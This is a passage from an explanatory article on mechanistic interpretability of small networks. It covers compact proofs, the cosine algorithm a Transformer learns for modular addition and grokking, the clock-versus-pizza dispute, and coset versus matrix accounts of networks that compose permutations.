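Researchers have applied the method to other small networks, including ones that learn group operations. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* reports accuracy bounds of at least 95% for 45% of these models. Each task has needed its own handwritten proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct many layers of a network.

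The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer. If the reconstruction is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ before layer $l$, and the layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $\delta_l$ is the new error from using the crosscoder to predict what the layer does. The factors multiply, so the compounding problem returns. If each of ten layers could triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to almost 600. For a whole language model the resulting bounds are vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing useful, although they are informative within a single MLP layer.

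To keep the proof short, the method assumes that each MLP neuron responds only to its strongest feature on a given input. It treats the influence of all other features as error, and this new error is useful in its own right. In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. Penalizing the other features during crosscoder training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

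The penalty also changed which features mattered to the output. When the researchers deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, while an ordinary crosscoder kept 10%. A stronger penalty made the crosscoder simpler in structure but a worse match for the model, halving the loss recovered by the full reconstruction.

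In the 2025 interview with Filan, Gross said he did not expect useful compact proofs about large deployed models unless developers trained the models to make proofs easier. One option is to train away small leftover components. Another is to estimate their typical effect by sampling, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that verifies properties of neural networks to prove agreement between a proxy and the original model, whereas a compact proof guarantees the original model's accuracy. For vision models, it finds circuits (subsets of a network's components) that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. It can also guarantee agreement when the values of the components outside the circuit vary within a given range.

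## Modular addition as a sum of cosines

Nanda and colleagues explained a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Unlike the maximum-finding network, it has an MLP. They reduced its output to a formula with five fitted numbers. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. It also has a lower test loss than the network, but that is poor evidence that it describes the network correctly.

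The network is a one-layer Transformer with four attention heads, 128-dimensional vectors, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalization. It reads three tokens ($a$, $b$ and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

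### Adding numbers by rotation

The algorithm represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a whole number $k$, it places the number $a$ at angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 to a number rotates its point by $k$ full turns, back to where it started, so the algorithm never has to compute a remainder.

1. The token embeddings convert $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few values of $k$.
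2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$ for the two angles, the identities are

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

3. The output weights compare the sum with each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the different values of $k$:

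$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Step 2 requires multiplying values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$. In step 3, the multipliers $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the network can store in its weights.

In addition modulo 7 with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, for example, the right answer is 1. With $k = 1$, the point for 3 is $(-0.90, 0.43)$ and the point for 5 is $(-0.22, -0.97)$. The identities in step 2 give $(0.62, 0.78)$, which is the point for 1. With all weights equal to 1, the logits are as follows.

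| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores 0.38 above the runner-up with one frequency and 1.60 above it with two. The cosines all peak together only at the right answer, so adding them suppresses the other answers.

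Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one, because their cosines differ by only 0.0015. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, since $14 \times 8 = 112$ is just short of a full turn, but with $k = 35$ its cosine is $-0.99$. The trained network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weights, the closest wrong answer is off by 16, and its sum of cosines is about 2.4 lower than the correct answer's.

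### How closely the parts match

Nanda and colleagues worked backwards from the output. The MLP affects the logits through two successive matrices, which they multiplied into a single 113 × 512 matrix $W_L$. They ignored the path that bypasses the MLP because replacing its contribution with its average left accuracy unchanged.

The matrix $W_L$ turned out to be almost entirely made of waves at the five key frequencies:

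$$W_L \approx \sum_k \mathbf{c}_k u_k^\top + \mathbf{s}_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $\mathbf{c}_k$ and $\mathbf{s}_k$ list the values of $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ for all 113 answers, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are directions in the space of MLP activations. These ten directions reproduce $W_L$ with a residual under 0.55% of its norm. According to the algorithm, the activations along $u_k$ should be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and those along $v_k$ to $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. A single cosine or sine term of this form explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance along each direction.

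The model outputs 113 logits for each of 12,769 inputs, about 1.4 million in total. Nanda and colleagues fitted the five coefficients $\alpha_k$ to these logits by least squares, which gave the 95% figure.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Each of these neurons also affects the logits almost entirely through waves at that frequency.

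Some of the multiplication happens in the attention layer. The attention from the equals sign to itself is negligible, so each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. The weight on $a$ is approximately

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\,[s(a) - s(b)],$$

where $s$ is a wave at one frequency. This fits each head's weights with 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance explained. If $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are what the head copies from the two positions, its output is

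$$A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}[v(a)+v(b)] + \gamma\,[s(a)-s(b)]\,[v(a)-v(b)].$$

The last term contains products such as $s(a)\,v(b)$, which step 2 needs. Two heads produce such products, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two heads have nearly opposite values of $\gamma$ and copy nearly the same information, so their products cancel and they only amplify the embeddings. The MLP therefore does the multiplying for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

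Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the test loss. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the softmax in the attention heads with a linear function | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the terms for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ in the MLP | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
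| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

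Changing the logits shows which parts of the output matter, but not how the network computed them. Removing the ten directions was almost certain to ruin the predictions, because other directions have almost no effect on the output of $W_L$. Replacing the neurons with polynomials is more informative because it changes 433 values inside the network. The loss rises by only 3%, so the polynomials preserve nearly everything about those neurons that affects performance.

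The formula fits some networks much less well. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), and every one that generalized used some version of the algorithm, with different key frequencies. Among one-layer networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the formula explained between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variance in the logits. The network at 63.9% still had a test accuracy above 99.95%. It had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and if their cosines are weighted equally, the right answer scores just 0.15 higher than the next-best answer. In the actual network, some of the right answer's lead probably comes from components that the formula leaves out.

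### Why the formula beats the network

The five-cosine formula has about a fifth of the network's test loss. A perfectly faithful proxy would have the same loss as the network, so the formula's lower loss shows that it does not match the network exactly.

Every cosine in the formula reaches its maximum at $c = a + b$, so with positive coefficients the formula gives the right answer on every input, whatever the network does. Fitting the coefficients only changes how much probability it assigns to that answer. The formula leaves out small irregular components of the network's logits, which sometimes favour a wrong answer.

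Very little irregularity is enough to explain the difference. When the loss is this small and there is one close rival, the loss on an input is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the right answer's lead over that rival in logits. The network's loss corresponds to a lead of 15.2 and the formula's to 16.9. Because the loss is exponential in the lead, inputs with an unusually small lead raise the average loss more than inputs with a large lead lower it. If the lead is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variation multiplies the average loss by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so a standard deviation of 1.8 logits would account for the whole factor of five.

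At this scale, the loss is sensitive to small residuals. The projection onto ten directions removes only the effect of the residual in $W_L$, which has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, yet the loss falls by half.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found a far larger gap between a proxy and its original. Swaroop trained MLPs with one hidden layer to add modulo 97 and gave 30% of the training examples a wrong label. The networks got only 0.40% of the validation pairs right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves of the same main frequency and phase. The resulting proxies got 95.8% of the same pairs right, so a proxy can agree with its network on at most 4.6% of them.

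The same procedure applied to random weights gave chance accuracy, so the waves reflect something in the trained networks. But a proxy's high accuracy doesn't show that it has even the shape of the weights right. In networks trained without wrong labels, the input weights are close to square waves, yet proxies with cosines scored 99.96% and proxies with square waves 99.92%.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, splits faithfulness into two scores. One is higher when the circuit performs better on the task, and the other measures how far the circuit's performance is above or below the full model's. A proxy that outperforms its original would score worse on a distance measure than one that matches it.

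*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares a circuit's answers with the model's and reports agreement separately for inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Nanda and colleagues' main network makes too few errors for this split to be useful. But they also trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Some of these networks were wrong on about 0.4% of test pairs, and the formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits. Since the formula is always correct, it would agree with these networks on about 99.6% of all pairs but on none of the pairs they get wrong.

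### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to track what happened before the network generalized. They defined two measures, both of which change the logits of the network at a given point in training:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the constant term and the terms for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. It is low if the network can already solve the task with these terms alone.
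- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs, where it is low if the network can still get them right by memorization.

The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
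| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely change, but excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies for pairs it had memorized. Test loss falls only when the network loses the memorized solution, which had been interfering with its outputs on new pairs. The sudden improvement therefore follows a long period of gradual change.

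Weight decay seems to drive the process, since the algorithm reaches the same training loss as memorization with smaller weights. The networks never generalized without weight decay or another form of regularization. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalized without a delay.

Both measures depend on the key frequencies of the fully trained network, so they describe grokking after the fact. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when test accuracy will jump.

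Swaroop found signs of the algorithm even earlier. When the networks trained without wrong labels first reached 99% training accuracy, they got essentially none of the validation pairs right, but the ideal waves read from their weights scored 85%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues found during memorization. Restricted loss keeps each component at its size in the network, while Swaroop's procedure gives every wave the same amplitude, which magnifies weak structure. Proxies that kept the learned amplitudes and biases were much less accurate at this stage, scoring 37% to 63% across noise levels.

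He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also describe three stages in two-layer networks that add modulo 23. In their account, several frequencies grow within each neuron during the first stage, memorization, and the one that starts with the largest amplitude and the best-aligned phases outgrows the others. In the second stage, test loss falls sharply while weight decay removes the other frequencies, though the weights as a whole are still growing. In the third, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights were already shrinking long before test loss fell, so the order of events may depend on the architecture.

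### How the MLP multiplies

The polynomials describe the neurons' outputs but not how the neurons compute them. A neuron adds up its inputs and sets negative results to zero, and it isn't obvious how this could multiply anything. In a later review of the original write-up, *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda acknowledged that some details of even this model were still unclear.

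Multiplication would be easy if neurons squared their inputs, because

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2 = \cos^2 wa + \cos^2 wb + 2\cos wa \cos wb.$$

ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, can do something similar because it contains an absolute value: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}|x|$. He and colleagues tested which term matters by replacing ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, but fell to about 4%, chance level, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have no part that is the same for $x$ and $-x$.

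In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues derived what the neurons compute together. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention to be equal on both numbers, so all the multiplying has to happen in the MLP. The MLP then receives the average of the two points on the circle. For the cosine, with $w$ for one key frequency,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

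and the sine has the same first factor. The average therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP has to double this angle.

Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. The input to neuron $i$ is proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi_i\right),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the neuron's phase. Its effect on the logit of $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$, so the output phase is twice the input phase. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. For one frequency, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, or about three degrees.

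With so many phases, the sum over neurons is close to an integral over all phases. Setting aside the factor that depends on $a-b$, let $\theta = w(a+b)/2 + \phi$ and $\delta = w(a+b-c)$. Then $wc + 2\phi = 2\theta - \delta$, and the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos(2\theta - \delta)\,d\theta = \cos\delta \int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta \cos 2\theta\, d\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\delta.$$

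The ReLU removes the half of the circle where $\cos\theta$ is negative, and the part of the integral with $\sin\delta$ vanishes by symmetry. The result is the cosine that the algorithm needs, $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. If the factor with $a-b$ is negative, the integral has the same value, because shifting every phase by $\pi$ reverses the sign of the neurons' inputs and leaves their output weights unchanged. The contribution of one frequency to the logits is therefore proportional to

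$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On this account, each neuron contributes one rectangle to a numerical estimate of the integral. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the estimate was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

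They also proved limits on the error without running the MLP on every input. The function being integrated has a slope of at most 2, which restricts how far it can depart from the top of each rectangle. They added an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. The proved limits were 48% to 70%, more than ten times the actual errors, but still informative because estimating the integral as zero would give an error of 100%. As with the maximum-finding network, the limits are loose because the proof adds up worst cases that partly cancel in practice. They also cover only the absolute-value part of the ReLU at each neuron's main frequency, so they do not guarantee the network's accuracy.

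The account fits most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. The numerical estimate was within 10% for 82% of the 358 key frequencies in these 100 networks.

The formula for the logits fits less well than the account of the neurons. It explains 86% of the variance in the main network's logits, while Nanda and colleagues' plain cosines, without the factor that depends on $a-b$, explain 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at double the main one. It contributes a term proportional to

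$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which favours the right answer most strongly when $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ is near zero and the main term is too weak to decide. The two terms together depend much less on $a-b$ than the main term does. When Yip and colleagues isolated the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the ranking reversed, with 99% for their formula and 85% for plain cosines.

Plain cosines therefore fit this network's logits better than those of the network Nanda and colleagues studied, where they explain 95%. The attention layer does no multiplying in this network, but in the other it multiplies at two of the five frequencies. The fit to the logits can't show this difference. The integral also doesn't necessarily explain the MLP in Nanda and colleagues' network, although *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that neurons in both kinds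 of network receive the same simple sum of two waves, one for each number.

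## Competing algorithms for modular addition and permutation groups

A network that places numbers on a circle can add two of them by adding their angles or by averaging their vectors. Both methods can give the correct answer on every input, so accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first method the clock and the second the pizza, and reports that small changes to the architecture affect which one a network learns. Two later papers argue that the networks are more alike than this distinction suggests. In a similar dispute, two teams trained the same kind of network to combine permutations and described different algorithms.

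### Adding angles or averaging vectors

Nanda and colleagues described the clock algorithm. For one frequency $w = 2\pi k/p$, its logit for answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. To compute this, the network has to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle, with $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, but averages $E_a$ and $E_b$, as Yip and colleagues' networks do. The average is $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ times the point on the circle at angle $w(a+b)/2$.

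All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and these lines cut the disc into slices like those of a pizza. The direction of the line gives the sum. The network still has to double the angle and remove the sign of the cosine factor, and absolute values can do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. With $t = w(a+b)/2$, taking the absolute values of the average's two coordinates and subtracting gives

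$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\left(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\right) \approx \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b)).$$

Doing the same with the axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the sine. The approximation is rough (at $t = 22.5°$ the two sides are 0.54 and 0.71), and trained networks use more elaborate versions. The resulting logit is the one Yip and colleagues derived, the clock's logit times $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$.

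That factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average does not distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it.

### Two metrics and a test

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers to add modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, so it weights both inputs equally, while Model B has trainable attention. Both learned circular embeddings.

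Gradient symmetricity measures whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients over a sample $S$ of triples:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Here $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for $c$ on input $(a,b)$. The pizza algorithm's logits depend only on $E_a + E_b$, so the gradients are equal and the score is 1. For an exact clock algorithm with one frequency, the gradients are unit vectors at angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$. Their similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.4% and Model B 33.4%. Model A's high score was almost guaranteed, since constant attention adds the embeddings before the MLP. Model B's score is well above zero, which suggests it isn't a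 pure clock.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit $L$ depends on $a-b$:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \mathrm{std}(L \mid a-b=d)}{\mathrm{std}(L)}$$

If the difference $a-b$ determines the logit, the numerator is zero, and so is the score. Pizza models typically score from 0 to 0.4 and clock models from 0.4 to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from Model A's embeddings and compared the remaining logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Logits that followed the pizza formula exactly would still score about 80% against the clock formula, because the pizza formula's extra factor only changes the size of each cosine. With fitted coefficients, which Nanda and colleagues used, they would score 81%. A clock fit in this range is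 therefore no evidence that a network adds angles.

Removing circles also changed the predictions in the way the two algorithms imply. With one circle, Model A was right on only 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, since pairs nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$, and with three circles it was 100%. These results are stronger evidence than either metric because they show that the networks fail on different inputs.

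To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and trainable attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly trainable attention learned the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of trainable attention to learn the clock algorithm. Some networks fell in between, possibly using clocks on some circles and pizzas on others.

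Neither algorithm describes most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Among one-layer Transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings by their strict criterion, and among those with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. In other networks, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

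In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that clocks and pizzas compute their features differently but argue that both implement one abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a linked list or a queue.

Their algorithm is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones that share no factors. Since $91 = 7 \times 13$, the remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine a number modulo 91. If a sum leaves remainder 3 modulo 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves remainder 10 modulo 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is in both sets. Sets like these, whose numbers are a fixed distance apart, are examples of cosets.

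A neuron can detect a coset with a single wave. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 depends only on the remainder modulo 6, so it has the same value throughout the coset 0, 6, 12 and so on. There are no such cosets modulo 67, because 67 is prime, but a wave of frequency 11 has nearly the same value at 0, 6, 12, 61 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency in a network favours a different approximate coset around the right answer, and only the right answer is at the centre of all of them.

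They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If the logits are sums of $m$ cosines with random frequencies and amplitude 1, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a modulus of 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.4. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. The number of frequencies required grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as did the number found in trained MLPs and in trained clock and pizza networks.

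Much of the evidence concerns what McCracken and colleagues call simple neurons, whose input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. When they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons, the networks still got every answer right in most training settings. Later layers of Transformers also needed terms that depend on $a+b$. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

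The logarithmic growth and the preference at 66 are predictions that could have failed. The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is much weaker because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, the definition covers every sinusoidal neuron. The analogy with the theorem is also loose, because an exact remainder leaves several answers tied, whereas modulo a prime one frequency is enough to identify the right answer, if only by a tiny margin. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) also describes a case where training doesn't produce a simple neuron, though the network has only one neuron.

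### The shape of the first layer

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that clocks do not occur naturally in trained networks. A simple neuron receives

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

For each pair $(a,b)$, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency define a point. If every neuron has equal phases, $\phi_L = \phi_R$, the points depend only on $E_a + E_b$ and form a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the network represents $E_a$ and $E_b$ separately, and the points form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. The clock algorithm would place all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle. Simple neurons can't do this, because no sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ equals $\cos(w(a+b))$.

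The torus can also support a correct solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with independent random phases give the right sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For the frequency they plotted in each network, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs: Transformers with constant attention, Transformers with trainable attention, MLPs that receive the sum of the embeddings, and MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side.

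For each neuron, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that activates it most, which lies on the line $a=b$ if the phases are equal. A statistical distance between the resulting distributions was 0.02 to 0.03 for the two Transformer designs, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the MLP with separate embeddings. They then counted the holes in each shape, which distinguish a disc from a circle or a torus. The first layers of both Transformer designs mostly formed discs, while the MLP with separate embeddings formed a torus.

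These results are good evidence that trainable attention multiplies much less than the clock requires, but not that it never multiplies. The remaining 1% of variance could matter to the output, as low-variance directions did in the bracket and code models. In networks with trainable attention, a few neurons contained an additional term in $a+b$, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. Nanda and colleagues' network also seems to be a mixture, since its attention multiplied at two of five frequencies.

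Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the metrics from *The Clock and the Pizza*, using every triple for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. The values for individual networks of the two Transformer designs overlapped on both metrics. The two groups still differed considerably in gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.77, compared with 0.98 between trainable attention and the MLP that receives the sum. On distance irrelevance, the two groups were only 0.21 apart.

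Distance irrelevance is a doubtful guide to the mechanism, because a weaker wave at double the frequency can compensate for the factor that depends on $a-b$. This happens in Yip and colleagues' main network, and Zhong and colleagues had found the same compensation in Model A, calling it an accompanying pizza. A network can therefore produce the clock's logits without adding angles.

The three papers disagree partly because they compare networks at different levels. Zhong and colleagues compare the operation that combines $a$ and $b$ within one frequency, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shape of the resulting values, and McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy of the whole network. Predicting behaviour sometimes requires the most detailed level. Neither the shared disc nor the abstract algorithm is enough to predict that Model A with one circle fails at particular differences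 while Model B does not.

### Matrices and cosets

The second dispute concerns permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of objects. Applying two permutations in sequence gives another permutation, and unlike in addition, the order matters. The networks are MLPs with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for the two inputs. They learn to combine pairs of the 120 permutations of five objects, which form a group called $S_5$. The product $ab$ means applying $b$ first and then $a$.

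Three objects have six permutations, which correspond to the six ways of mapping an equilateral triangle onto itself. Each permutation can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This assignment of matrices is called a representation, and an irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the permutation that moves nothing, 0 for the three reflections and −1 for the two rotations. One can therefore check whether $c = ab$ by computing the trace of the matrix for $abc^{-1}$ and seeing whether it is 2.

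Cosets sort the same six permutations by where they send one object. Two permutations leave object 1 in place, two send it to position 2, and two send it to position 3. The two that leave it in place form a subgroup, because combining them never produces any other permutation, and the three pairs are the cosets of that subgroup. Knowing a permutation's coset for every object is enough to identify the permutation.

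Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose group elements by multiplying matrices. In their account, the embeddings contain the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output layer computes the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$ as the logit for $c$. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

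The $S_5$ network they studied most closely used two representations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 or −1, that gives a permutation's parity. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together, the traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only these traces as logits reduced the test loss by 70%. The two representations accounted for nearly all of the embeddings. Only 11.3% of the variance in the main group of neurons was of the form $\rho(ab)$, but removing it raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

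Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons almost exactly. This result adds little, because they first projected the neurons' activations onto the space that the matrix entries span. If the projected activations span that whole space, a change of basis will always produce the matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on $S_5$ in the same way and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. They found instead that each input's contribution to a neuron was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

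A typical neuron checks whether $ab$ sends a particular object to a particular position, such as object 1 to position 5. The permutation $b$ sends object 1 to some position $k$, and $a$ moves the object at position $k'$ to position 5. The product therefore sends object 1 to position 5 exactly when $k = k'$. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible positions $k$, and the same values with opposite signs to the positions $k'$. The two values sum to zero only when the positions match. Of the 25 possible combinations, 5 give a zero sum, 10 a positive sum and 10 a negative sum. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero too, so the network needs other neurons to distinguish them from matches.

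### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The two accounts predict the same logits. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace for $abc^{-1}$ is therefore the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position, minus one. A network that counts matching cosets produces these logits, up to a constant, without multiplying matrices.

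The embeddings also can't show whether a network uses matrices or cosets, because both algorithms would need the same 16-dimensional space. Functions that depend only on where a permutation sends one object span 16 dimensions, apart from constants, and the entries of the standard representation span the same 16. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) worked out from the multiplication table alone that the smallest sufficient space for $S_5$ has 16 of the 120 input dimensions, with two candidates of that size. In ordinary training, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings ended up in one of them. Restricting networks to this space from the start cut the median time to generalize from 64,050 steps to 150. If only the sign representation remained, no network could exceed an accuracy of 1/60.

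Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening in the networks.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
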